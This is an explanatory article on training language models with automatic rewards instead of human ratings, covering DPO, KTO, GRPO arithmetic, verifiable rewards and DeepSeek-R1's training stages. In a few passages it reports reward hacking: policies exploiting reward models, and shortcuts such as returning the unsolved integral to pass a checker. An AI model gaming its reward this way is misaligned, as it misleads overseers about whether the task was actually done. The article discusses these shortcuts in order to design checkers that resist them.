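# Training language models by reinforcement learning from prompts alone, without human preference labels

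## What does it mean to train a language model from prompts alone?

A language model is a program that continues text. Training one from prompts alone means improving it with a list of questions and instructions, without example answers to copy or people to rate the model's answers. The model answers each prompt, usually several times. An automatic procedure scores the answers, and a learning algorithm makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The procedure may be a short program, a comparison with an answer key, a second language model that checks each answer against written criteria, or a measure of how well the model's answers agree with one another. Developers used human ratings before they used automatic scoring, and they often use both on the same model.

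A prompt is the text given to the model, and a response is one complete answer. The model writes a response one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, drawing each token at random from probabilities it has just computed. Multiplying the probabilities of the drawn tokens gives the probability of the whole response. Researchers therefore treat the model as a policy, which is a rule, written $\pi(y \mid x)$, that gives every possible response $y$ to a prompt $x$ some probability. The term comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system tries things and learns from scores. Because the policy draws at random, the same prompt can produce a correct response on one attempt and a wrong one on the next, and training from prompts depends on that variation.

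The reward, $r(x, y)$, is a number that scores one response. Training adjusts the model's parameters, $\theta$, to make the average reward as high as possible, usually with a brake:

$$\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

The first term is the average reward over the prompts and the responses that the policy samples for them. The second term is a penalty based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the policy has moved from $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, typically a copy of the model from before this stage of training. The constant $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The formula works for any $r$, and learning from people differs from learning from prompts alone mostly in who or what computes $r$.

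### Learning from human comparisons

A language model makes a poor assistant right after pretraining, the long first phase in which it learns to predict text. The RLHF Book, Nathan Lambert's online textbook on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), illustrates this with the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The pretrained model Llama 3.1 405B Base names George W. Bush, then continues with fragments about gambling law and the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, which researchers built on that model, answers in two sentences and stops.

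The standard recipe for getting from one to the other came from OpenAI. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) hired about 40 contractors and trained GPT-3 in three steps. Contractors first wrote good answers to a set of prompts, and the researchers trained the model to imitate them. Contractors then ranked between four and nine responses to the same prompt, and the researchers used the rankings to train a reward model, a second language model that takes a prompt $x$ and a response $y$ and returns a single number $r(x,y)$ instead of text. Its training assumes the Bradley–Terry model, in which a person prefers response $y_1$ to $y_2$ with probability $\sigma(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2))$, where $\sigma$ is an S-shaped curve running from 0 to 1. Finally, the researchers ran reinforcement learning with an algorithm called proximal policy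 optimization (PPO), using the reward model's output as the reward, and named the result InstructGPT. Raters preferred the responses of its 1.3-billion-parameter version to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

Ouyang and colleagues list the prompts for that final step as a separate dataset "without any human labels". The prompts needed no labels because the reward model scored the responses in place of human raters. Prompt-only files have therefore been part of the method from the start, and one can infer little from their presence in a training pipeline about how much human judgement went into the scores.

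PPO is laborious. It keeps several models in play and samples new responses throughout training. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to skip it, now known as DPO. They started from the objective above, whose best policy has a known form:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

Here $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible response, far too expensive to compute. But the equation also works backwards, giving the reward in terms of the policy: $r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$. The Bradley–Terry model needs only the difference between the rewards of two responses to one prompt, and since $Z$ depends on the prompt alone, it cancels. What remains of each response's reward is a score, $s(y) = \beta \log\big(\pi_\theta(y \mid x) / \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y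 \mid x)\big)$, which is positive when the policy in training gives the response a higher probability than $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ does. The loss for a preference pair, with $y_w$ the preferred response and $y_l$ the rejected one, is then:

$$-\log \sigma\big(s(y_w) - s(y_l)\big)$$

Lowering this loss widens the gap between the two responses, and the update gives the most weight to pairs that the model currently ranks in the wrong order. DPO trains no separate reward model and samples no responses during training. According to Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer*, a guide to one widely available implementation, the gap typically widens because the rejected response becomes less likely, rather than because the preferred one becomes more likely.

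Preference pairs remain awkward to collect, since a user who clicks a thumbs-down button has judged only one response. *KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) introduced a method that learns from such single judgements. KTO stands for Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, after the psychologists whose prospect theory describes how people weigh gains and losses against a reference point. The method takes the log-ratio that DPO uses as an implied reward and compares it with a reference point, an estimate of how far the policy has drifted overall. It then pushes good responses above that point and bad ones below it. When the researchers split $n$ preference pairs into $2n$ separately labelled responses, KTO matched or beat DPO on models of 1 to 30 billion parameters, even though the split discards the information about which response beat which. They also tried a simpler method, a version of PPO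 on fixed data with a reward of +1 for every preferred response and −1 for every rejected one. It performed about as well as DPO on all but the largest model, though it was sensitive to its settings. These results suggest that a model can learn a good deal from yes-or-no scores, which a program can often supply.

### One prompt, three records

Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets, maintains a software library called TRL for this sort of training. The columns that each method expects appear in Hugging Face's *Dataset formats and types*. Here is one algebra problem in three of those formats:

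```
Preference pair (for DPO)
{"prompt": "Solve the equation 2x + 3 = 7.",
 "chosen": "x = 2",
 "rejected": "x = 5"}

Good/bad label (for KTO)
{"prompt": "Solve the equation 2x + 3 = 7.",
 "completion": "x = 2",
 "label": True}

Prompt only (for GRPO)
{"prompt": "Solve the equation 2x + 3 = 7."}
```

GRPO, or group relative policy optimization, is a reinforcement learning algorithm that scores several responses to a prompt against their own average.

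Conversion between the formats works in only one direction. Hugging Face's *KTO Trainer* explains that TRL's KTO software automatically splits a pair into two labelled responses, and a user can reduce either kind of record to its prompt. The library has no tool for going back, because a bare prompt contains no information about what makes a response good or bad.

The training run has to produce everything that the third record leaves out. This takes computing time, and generating responses is often the slowest part of the process. The advantage is that the current policy writes new responses every time. Lambert points out in *Preference Data*, a chapter of his textbook, that preference data works best when its responses come from the model in training or a closely related model. A file of pairs therefore becomes less useful as the model changes.

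### What can travel with the prompt

A record in a prompt-only dataset may contain more than the prompt. According to Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer*, TRL's version of GRPO passes each response to the reward function along with any extra columns in the dataset. These columns describe the task, never a particular response, and their contents depend on what the reward function checks.

Some checks need no data beyond the prompts. One example in the documentation rewards longer responses, and another tests whether a response puts its reasoning and its answer inside the right markers. These functions work on any prompt because they don't check whether the answer is correct. The format test would give full marks to "x = 5" if the markers were in place, whether or not it was correct.

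Other checks need settings. If an instruction requires an answer of exactly three paragraphs, for example, the record has to name a paragraph-counting function and supply the number 3. In *Tülu 3*, a project of the Allen Institute for AI, Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) made about half of their roughly 30,000 training prompts by attaching such constraints to ordinary instructions. They had a verification function for each type of constraint.

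The algebra problem is naturally paired with a reference answer, stored in another column as `"ground_truth": "2"`. The reward function finds the final answer in the response, compares it with the stored one, and returns 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. Lambert and colleagues did much the same with the other half of their prompts, which came from two collections of mathematics problems.

A prompt that asks for an essay or medical advice has no single right answer to store, so the column can instead hold a rubric, a list of weighted criteria. A language model acting as judge applies these criteria to each response.

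Training from prompts alone still requires human work. Somebody chose the equation, worked out that $x$ is 2, and wrote the function that finds the answer inside a page of working. But nobody rates the responses by reading "x = 5" and marking it down. The field's language tends to blur this distinction. Lambert and colleagues describe their prompts as having "ground truth labels", by which they mean correct answers and checks that belong to the tasks, not opinions about responses. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek-AI announced that it could do without "human-labeled reasoning trajectories", meaning worked solutions for the model to imitate. Neither phrase implies that the tasks required no human work.

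A mistake in the scoring code can spoil a whole category of prompts, whereas a careless rater's mistake spoils one comparison. One example in Hugging Face's documentation mixes mathematics with programming. It tags the programming problems "code", but the function that should score them looks for "coding". As printed, neither of the example's two reward functions would return a score for those problems.

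### The scorer and the algorithm are separate choices

People often use DPO with human preferences and GRPO with automatic checks, but either method can use either source. Lambert describes how a program can build preference pairs for DPO. In mathematics, a correct response becomes the chosen one and an incorrect response the rejected one. For a request such as a goldfish poem in which every sentence starts with the letter g, the chosen response is one that obeys the constraint. These pairs look like human preference data, though no person rated them. TRL's GRPO software accepts either a hand-written function or a reward model, and that model may have been trained on human comparisons.

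| Source of the score | Reinforcement learning on sampled responses | DPO on pairs |
|---|---|---|
| People | InstructGPT, by way of a reward model | The original DPO method |
| A program | The final training stage of Tülu 3 | Correct response chosen, wrong one rejected |
| Another language model | The helpfulness reward in DeepSeek-R1, by way of a reward model | The synthetic pairs in Tülu 3 |

Experiments support treating the two choices separately. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) compared DPO and GRPO on tasks with and without checkable answers. They performed about equally well when DPO, like GRPO, learned online, from responses the current policy had just sampled. Offline DPO, which learns from a fixed set of responses collected earlier, did significantly worse, so fresh responses mattered more in these tests than the choice between the two algorithms.

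Using a program to help label response pairs does not guarantee better pairs. Lambert and colleagues generated more than 66,000 pairs for instructions with constraints and kept the roughly 26,000 whose preferred response passed the program's check. Adding these pairs raised the model's score on a benchmark of such instructions by only one point and slightly lowered its average across all tests.

Reinforcement learning with a program as the scorer is now called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). *Hybrid-LoRA* (2026) contrasts it with preference-based reinforcement learning and defines it as using a "rule-based or programmatic verifier" to assign the reward, according to whether the answer is correct or otherwise passes the check. Lambert and colleagues introduced the name with Tülu 3 in November 2024. They kept the RLHF objective and replaced the reward model with a function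 that returns 10 for a verified response and 0 for any other. They credit earlier work that had used correct answers to improve models at mathematics and the results of running code to improve them at programming. Their own version still relied on preference data, because it started from a model that had already gone through DPO. DeepSeek-R1 made the method prominent in January 2025, after DeepSeek-AI had trained a first version, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, on rule-based rewards with no demonstrations beforehand.

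## How does a model learn from a checker's verdicts?

A checker returns one number for a whole response, which may be thousands of tokens long. The number doesn't show which tokens contributed to the result, but the learning algorithm still has to raise or lower the probability of each one. GRPO is the most widely used method for doing this in RLVR, and its arithmetic is simple enough to do by hand.

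*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced GRPO about a year before DeepSeek-R1, using a learned reward model rather than a checker to score responses. GRPO's purpose was to replace PPO's value model, a second network that predicts the eventual reward from an unfinished response so that the algorithm can tell whether a result was better or worse than expected. A value model is typically about as large as the policy, and it is hard to train when the only reward comes after the last token. GRPO samples several responses to the same prompt and uses their average score in place of the prediction.

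### One update by hand

Take the equation 2x + 3 = 7 again, with 2 as its stored answer, and a model weak enough to get it wrong most of the time. The policy writes eight responses. Two end in "x = 2" and six end in something else, so the checker returns two ones and six zeros. GRPO then computes an advantage for each response, which measures how much better or worse it scored than the group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

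Here $G$ is the number of responses in the group. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Each correct response gets (1 − 0.25)/0.433, or about +1.73, and each wrong one gets −0.25/0.433, or about −0.58. Dividing by the standard deviation cancels the scale of the reward. *DAPO* (2025), an open-source training system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, uses rewards of +1 and −1 instead of 1 and 0 and gets the same advantages.

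Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, gives the general rule. If a fraction $p$ of the responses pass, each pass has an advantage of $\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$ and each failure has $-\sqrt{p/(1-p)}$. For a group of eight:

| Correct responses | Advantage of a correct response | Advantage of a wrong response |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
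| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | – |

A single success among many failures therefore changes the model a lot, as does a single failure among many successes. A large change is useful when the success came from good reasoning. But *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (2026) points out that a response that reached the right answer by luck gets the same large weight, and luck is a more likely explanation when nearly every other attempt failed.

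The advantages then feed into an update of the model's parameters. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning*, a chapter of his textbook, reduces this kind of update to one line. With $y_t$ for the token at position $t$ and $y_{<t}$ for the tokens before it, it reads:

$$\Delta\theta \;\propto\; A \,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

The gradient on the right is the direction to change the parameters to make this token more likely. The update moves the parameters in that direction if the advantage is positive and in the opposite direction if it is negative. In GRPO's basic form, every token in a response has the same advantage, so if a correct response contains a mistake that the model later corrected, the update reinforces the mistake too. Only training on many responses corrects for this, because tokens that lead to wrong answers appear more often in incorrect responses.

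GRPO also limits the size of the step. A training run usually generates a large batch of responses and makes several updates from it, so after the first update the policy is no longer quite the one that wrote the responses. Let $\rho$ be a token's probability under the current policy divided by its probability when the model wrote it. GRPO borrows a rule from PPO and maximizes:

$$\min\big(\rho A,\; \mathrm{clip}(\rho,\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\, A\big)$$

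The clip function keeps $\rho$ between the two bounds. Once a token from a correct response has become more than $1+\varepsilon$ times as likely as before, raising its probability further does not increase the objective, so the token stops contributing to the update. The lower bound likewise limits how far the update lowers the probability of tokens from wrong responses.

The usual setting is $\varepsilon = 0.2$, and *DAPO* shows why this can hold back exploration. A token with a probability of 0.01 can rise only to 0.012 before the limit applies, while a token at 0.9 has a limit of 1.08, which it can never reach because probabilities stop at 1. Common tokens can therefore quickly become near-certain while rare ones hardly move. *DAPO* raises the upper bound on the ratio of new to old probability to 1.28 and leaves the lower bound at 0.8. In the first reinforcement learning stage of DeepSeek-R1,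 DeepSeek set $\varepsilon$ to 10, so a probability could grow elevenfold before the limit applied.

GRPO's last ingredient, a KL penalty for drifting from a reference model, is optional. Its weight is $\beta$, as in the RLHF objective. DeepSeekMath set $\beta$ to 0.04. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's training used 0.001 and also replaced the reference model with the latest policy every 400 steps, so the policy could keep moving away from its starting point. DAPO dropped the penalty on the grounds that a model learning to reason at length has to move far from where it started.

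GRPO uses less memory than PPO and needs less tuning, but it doesn't clearly train a better model. In a comparison on mathematics problems in *DeepSeek-R1*, PPO did considerably worse than GRPO when one of its settings was left at the default value, but came close once the researchers tuned that setting.

### Prompts that give no signal

If all eight responses are correct, or all eight are wrong, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero. The model then learns nothing from that prompt, although generating the responses took as much computing time as for any other.

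Groups in which every response gets the same verdict, and which therefore give no signal, are common. If the model solves a prompt with probability $p$, a group of $G$ responses is all correct or all wrong with probability $p^G + (1-p)^G$. For eight responses, that is under 1% when $p$ is 0.5, about 43% when $p$ is 0.1 or 0.9, and about 92% when $p$ is 0.01 or 0.99. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) describes a simulated training run on 6,000 prompts, in which the share of these groups rose towards 100% as the simulated model mastered the prompts. The share is also high when a model rarely succeeds, because most groups then contain only failures. *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (2026), which studies models trained too long on example answers before reinforcement learning, reports that 85% of groups gave no signal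 at the worst point of training.

DAPO addresses this by filtering. It samples 16 responses for each prompt and discards any group in which all are correct or all are wrong. It keeps drawing new prompts until it has a full batch of groups with mixed results. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-32B, a pretrained model from Alibaba, and tested it on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition whose answers are whole numbers. Plain GRPO reached 30%. Four other changes brought the score to 42%, and filtering raised it to 50%. Filtering was added last, so the eight-point gain is its effect on top of the other changes. It required more sampling, but the model needed fewer updates to reach the same score, and total training time changed little.

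Filtering keeps uninformative groups from diluting the update, but the model learns nothing from the discarded prompts. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) argues that with a fixed group size, hard prompts will almost certainly show no success and drop out, which leaves the model training on problems of middling difficulty. Its method samples more responses for prompts that have not yet produced both successes and failures. For a prompt with a 1% success rate, sampling 64 responses instead of 8 cuts the chance of an uninformative group from 92% to 53%.

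Drawing more samples helps only if the model's probability p of answering the prompt correctly is above zero. *Thompson-Sampled Curriculum for GRPO* (2026) states, "No sampler can create a gradient on a prompt with p = 0." When p is zero, developers need different prompts or a different starting model.

### Why the starting model must sometimes succeed

The same limit appears in the objective itself, whatever the algorithm. The best policy under the KL penalty, the one from which DPO's derivation starts, multiplies the original probability of each response by $e^{r/\beta}$ and then rescales so that the total is one. With a pass/fail reward the factor is $e^{1/\beta}$ for every correct response and 1 for every wrong one. If the correct responses had a combined probability of $p$ before training, their share afterwards is:

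$$p^* = \frac{p\,e^{1/\beta}}{p\,e^{1/\beta} + 1 - p}$$

With $\beta = 0.5$, the factor is about 7.4. A success rate of 0.1 becomes about 0.45, and 0.01 becomes about 0.07. A success rate of zero stays at zero however small $\beta$ is, because multiplying zero by any factor gives zero.

Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, solves the formula for $\beta$. To reach a success rate of 90%, a model that starts at 10% needs a $\beta$ of about 0.23, and one that starts at 50% needs about 0.45. The same $\beta$ therefore sets a different target success rate for models that start at different rates.

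GRPO raises the success rate more than the formula suggests, because it divides by the standard deviation of the rewards. Mroueh derived the equivalent formula for GRPO, which replaces the exponent $1/\beta$ with roughly $1/\big(\beta\sqrt{p(1-p)}\big)$. Since $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ is never more than one half, the exponent at least doubles. For the prompt that started at 0.1, with $\beta = 0.5$, one ideal round of GRPO gives about 0.99 rather than 0.45. Mroueh also proved that the success rate always settles above its starting value if that value is strictly between 0 and 1.

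The proof assumes no clipping and a model flexible enough to represent any policy, and real training falls well short of the proven result. Mroueh trained a half-billion-parameter model on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, with $\beta = 0.1$. The average success rate on test questions, which the model had not trained on, rose from 21% to 37.5%. Questions that the starting model never solved in 50 attempts mostly stayed unsolved, as the theory predicts.

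A language model gives every possible response some probability, so $p$ is never exactly zero, but it can be so small that no success turns up in practice. At a success rate of one in a million and 16 responses per visit, a training run would need about 62,500 visits to the prompt, on average, to see its first correct answer. A weak starting model can also send training in the wrong direction. *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) proves, for a very simple setting, that the outcome depends on how often the starting model picks the right reasoning step. If it often picks bad steps, and those sometimes lead to the right answer anyway, training can reinforce them instead. *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (2026) cites a controlled experiment which found that the best prompts are just within the model's reach, neither already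 solved nor hopeless.

One question is whether RLVR teaches a model anything new or only makes it more reliable at what it could already do. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) compared models before and after RLVR by how many problems they solved at least once in $k$ attempts. The trained models solved more problems than the originals when $k$ was small, but fewer when it was large. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) likewise found in *The Invisible Leash* that the questions only the original model solved outnumbered those only the trained model solved. Researchers call this sharpening, meaning that training concentrates probability on solutions the model already found easily and makes others less likely.

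The penalised optimum keeps all correct responses in their original proportions, since it multiplies their probabilities by the same factor. But an actual model may be unable to represent that optimum. Dymetman built a toy example with nine correct sequences and a model too simple to reproduce the right mixture of them. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the trained model put 97% of its probability on a single sequence. Matrenok, Menet and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training*, offer another reason for this concentration. Raising a success rate from 0.9 to 1 adds as much reward as raising it from 0 to 0.1, but is usually far easier. They correct for this by scaling the reward to the difficulty of the prompt. In one version, which aims at one success in four attempts, a correct answer counts for about 2.9 on a prompt where the trained model should succeed a tenth of the time,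 and for 0.004 where it should succeed nine times in ten.

DAPO gives a more optimistic interpretation of its results. Early in training, its model almost never checked or reconsidered its work, and later it did so regularly, which the paper describes as an entirely new mode of reasoning. But the model already did this occasionally, and the formula predicts that training will amplify rare behaviour. Whether the behaviour is new or amplified may not matter much to a user, since a solution that appears once in ten thousand attempts is of little use until it becomes common.

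### DeepSeek-R1-Zero and DeepSeek-R1

DeepSeek-R1-Zero is the best-known test of how much a model can learn from a rule-based reward alone. DeepSeek-AI started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a pretrained model with 671 billion parameters. It suspected that human solutions would narrow what the model tried, so it left out demonstrations. *Nature* published a version of the paper in September 2025 as *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*.

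The reward gave equal weight to accuracy and format. The accuracy reward compared the final answer to a mathematics problem with the reference answer, or ran a program against test cases. The format reward checked that the model had put its reasoning between the required markers. DeepSeek-AI did not use a neural reward model for reasoning tasks because it had found that policies learn to exploit such models during large-scale training, and because retraining them would have taken more computing and complicated the pipeline. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* (2025) described GRPO as the model scoring its own attempts, which is easy to misread because the rules assigned the scores and the attempts supplied only the average score.

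Each training step used 32 questions with 16 responses apiece, and training ran for 10,400 steps. The model's score on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, or to 86.7% when it gave its most common answer across repeated attempts. Its responses grew longer, and it began to re-examine its steps and try alternatives, with a sudden increase in the word "wait", although the developers had not written a reward for these behaviors. Part of the late improvement came from a higher limit on response length, since scores jumped when the developers doubled it after step 8,200.

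The starting score of 15.6% matters as much as the final one because it shows that the model could already solve some problems before reinforcement learning. DeepSeek-V3-Base's pretraining data included a great deal of mathematics and code, along with web pages containing answers written by OpenAI's models. *DeepSeek-R1* credits this pretraining with enabling the model to produce plausible solutions for reinforcement learning to select from.

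It was also unpleasant to read. DeepSeek-R1-Zero sometimes mixed English and Chinese in a single chain of reasoning, and it did poorly at writing and open-ended questions, for which it had received no training. DeepSeek-AI built DeepSeek-R1 to fix these faults, in four stages:

1. **Supervised training on a few thousand examples.** R1-Zero generated solutions, and filters kept the correct and readable ones. Human annotators rewrote some in a conversational style, a language model rewrote more in the same manner, and people checked the results.
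2. **Reinforcement learning with rules.** The developers added a reward for the share of words in the right language. It slightly lowered performance, and they accepted the loss for the sake of readability.
3. **More supervised training.** The model's best responses joined examples from outside reasoning, about 800,000 in all according to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey since updated to cover R1.
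4. **Reinforcement learning with rules and reward models.** Rules still scored the reasoning tasks, while reward models scored helpfulness and safety.

The percentage scores after each stage show what each kind of training contributed. IF-Eval tests whether a model follows explicit instructions, and AlpacaEval 2.0 uses a language model to judge responses to everyday requests.

| Model | AIME 2024 | IF-Eval | AlpacaEval 2.0 |
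|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 77.9 | 46.6 | 24.7 |
| After stage 1 | 59.0 | 71.7 | 50.1 |
| After stage 2 | 74.0 | 72.0 | 55.8 |
| After stage 3 | 78.1 | 78.1 | 62.1 |
| R1 (after stage 4) | 79.8 | 83.3 | 87.6 |

The stages that used human examples and preference rewards made R1 a usable assistant but added little to its reasoning. Training on a few thousand examples made the model much better at following instructions and much worse at mathematics, and reinforcement learning with rule-based rewards then recovered most of the loss. The final stage hardly changed the mathematics score but added 25 points on AlpacaEval. It used preference rewards for only the last 400 of its 1,700 steps, because longer exposure led to reward hacking. R1 scored lower than R1-Zero on some tests, with 78.8% against 88.1% on a Chinese mathematics olympiad and 71.5% against 75.8% on graduate-level science questions.

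### Estimating a reward and searching for one

Preference training and RLVR can share an objective and even an algorithm, but they face different statistical problems. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes preference training as estimation. Nobody can observe the reward behind people's ratings, so the reward model estimates it from comparisons by people who disagree with one another and make mistakes. In one example, the prompt asks who the president of South Africa is. One response names Jacob Zuma, while the preferred response names Cyril Ramaphosa and advises the user to check a recent source. The label records which response the rater chose, but not whether the rater chose it for the name, the advice or the length.

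Comparisons also do not set a zero point for rewards, because the Bradley–Terry model uses only the differences between them. A reward model trained on comparisons can rank two responses, but no fixed score separates acceptable responses from unacceptable ones.

In RLVR the reward is known as soon as the checker has run, and a reward of 1 means the same thing on every prompt, at least when the checker is right. The hard part is producing a response that earns it. *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (2026) shows that the signal-to-noise ratio of the gradient from a single sampled response is at most the square root of the success rate. The ratio is therefore at most 0.1 when one response in a hundred succeeds, and at most 0.01 when one in ten thousand does. A stronger starting model, easier prompts or more samples would help, but better raters would not.

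The two problems differ most clearly when a model gets everything wrong. A person comparing two failed proofs can still see that one came closer, and the model can learn from that preference. A pass/fail checker gives both proofs zero, so the model can't learn from the difference between them.

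## Which tasks can a rule check?

Most of what people ask of a language model has no automatic check. A program can tell whether $x$ equals 2, but not whether a letter of condolence strikes the right tone. A task suits training with a rule-based checker if it meets five conditions:

1. A check exists, and informed people would accept its verdicts.
2. The check is cheap enough to run on every response.
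3. It passes right answers and fails wrong ones.
4. No shortcut satisfies it more easily than doing the task.
5. The policy succeeds some of the time.

The model must sometimes succeed because, under GRPO, it learns nothing from a group of identical scores. The other conditions resemble those the AI researcher Jason Wei lists in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*. Wei also asks for a reward fine enough to rank many solutions, which helps but isn't essential, since DeepSeek-R1-Zero was trained with pass/fail rewards. His "verifier's law" holds that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it. He predicts that AI will solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify, though in a training run "solvable" has to mean that the current model sometimes solves the task.

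Large training runs produce too many responses to mark by hand, so the check must be fast. DeepSeek-R1-Zero produced about 5.3 million responses during training. Marking them by hand at a minute each would take one person about 44 years of full-time work. A program that takes a second per response would need two months on one machine, and far less on many.

It is harder to get people to agree on what counts as right. In *What is RLVR?*, the preface to an online textbook, Kyars calls writing "extremely unverifiable". *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) attributes the problem to prompts that don't settle which answers are acceptable. If one reader likes a poem, another dislikes it, and nothing in the prompt distinguishes the two readers, no fixed rule can be right for both. Having many good answers doesn't cause this problem, because a checker can accept them all.

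*What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to reinforcement learning after pretraining, recommends making tasks verifiable wherever possible, partly because flattery can't change the result of a program that runs tests. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists only one way a reward based on such checks can fail, which is that a response passes without being correct. This failure takes many forms, which vary with the kind of task.

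### Why checking can be easier than solving

Solving a Sudoku can mean trying many combinations of digits, but checking a finished grid only means looking at nine rows, nine columns and nine boxes, and confirming that the original clues are still in place. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) argues that this difference in effort makes a checker a durable source of reward, because a compiler or a proof checker works just as well when the model improves.

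Some answers are no easier to check than to produce. Wei points out that checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work as adding them. Checking every claim in an essay can take longer than writing the essay, and a diet that someone describes in one sentence would take years to test.

People can often make responses easier to check by doing some work in advance. A competition problem may be hard to mark from scratch, but once somebody has solved it, a program can compare any number of responses with the answer. Test cases similarly let a program check code. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* likens this stored information to the certificates of complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems require. A certificate is extra information that lets a fast program confirm an answer, and NP is the class of problems whose correct answers have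 one. The comparison is helpful, but answer keys are less reliable than certificates, because a false certificate fails the check while a wrong answer key makes the checker reject correct responses.

The blog post *rethinking verifiability* distinguishes problems whose solutions anyone can check from those whose solutions can be checked only with privileged information, such as a known answer. After training, a user with a new problem can still run the first kind of check on the model's output, but can't compare the output with an answer key unless somebody has already solved the problem.

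### An antiderivative checked without an answer key

Calculus offers a clear example of a problem that needs no key. Suppose the prompt asks for an antiderivative of $x\cos x$, meaning a function $F$ whose slope at every point $x$ is $x\cos x$. Finding $F$ takes a technique called integration by parts. Checking a proposed $F$ takes only arithmetic, because a program can estimate its slope from two nearby values:

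$$F'(x) \approx \frac{F(x+h) - F(x-h)}{2h}$$

With $h = 0.001$, here are the results for a correct response, $x\sin x + \cos x$, and for one with a sign error, $x\sin x - \cos x$:

| $x$ | $x\cos x$ | Slope of $x\sin x + \cos x$ | Slope of $x\sin x - \cos x$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.4388 | 0.4388 | 1.3976 |
| 1 | 0.5403 | 0.5403 | 2.2232 |
| 2 | −0.8323 | −0.8323 | 0.9863 |

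The correct response matches at every point and earns a reward of 1. The wrong one matches at $x = 0$, so a checker that sampled only that point would pass it. Checking several randomly chosen points makes such an accident very unlikely. The checker also correctly accepts $x\sin x + \cos x + 7$, because adding a constant doesn't change the slope, whereas a crude comparison with a stored answer would reject it.

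The model could also take a shortcut in this example by returning the original problem, "the integral of $x\cos x$", as its answer. If the checker's software can evaluate integrals, that response has the right slope and would pass, so the checker has to reject any answer that still contains an integral sign.

*LADDER* (2025) describes a method for training models on such integration problems, though it checks answers by numerical integration rather than differentiation. The method also generates a tree of progressively simpler variants of each hard integral, so that a weak model has some problems it can solve.

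### From final answers to final states

**Mathematics with a final answer.** As with the equation 2x + 3 = 7, the checker compares the response's final answer with a stored one. It first puts both into a standard form, so that 1/2 and 0.5 count as equal. It ignores the reasoning, so lucky guesses pass, which matters most when there are few possible answers. Nemotron-CrossThink, as described by He and colleagues, converts questions from the web into multiple choice so that a program can mark them, but with four options a random guess passes a quarter of the time.

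Comparison rules work less well on longer or less regular answers, and some developers now use a language model to decide whether two answers are equivalent. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) describes a model whose developers kept rule-based checkers for logic, code and instruction following but used model-based ones for science and mathematics. Over 450 training steps, the change gave an average improvement of 2.0% over math-verify, a standard rule-based tool. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) suggests that the benefit depends on the questions. On an existing mathematics dataset, three checkers produced average scores between 28.67 and 30.45. The choice of checker made much more difference on a new collection whose answers were harder to verify.

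**Code.** The record holds test cases, usually inputs with their expected outputs. The checker runs the program in an isolated environment and compares its outputs with the expected ones. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) notes that DeepSeek-R1's training used test cases from LeetCode, a site for programming practice. The record doesn't need a reference solution, and a program can even produce the expected outputs. The check doesn't cover inputs that the tests leave out, or measure whether the code is readable or secure.

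**Formal proofs.** A proof assistant such as Lean is software that checks whether each step of a proof follows from the rules of logic. The record holds only the theorem, written in Lean's language. According to He et al., finding a proof can take a mathematician weeks or years, while Lean checks it in seconds. Lean can't check whether the formal statement means what its author intended. This matters for systems such as AlphaProof, which trained on millions of problems that software had translated into formal language. A mistranslated theorem may still be good practice if it is provable, but proving it doesn't solve the original problem.

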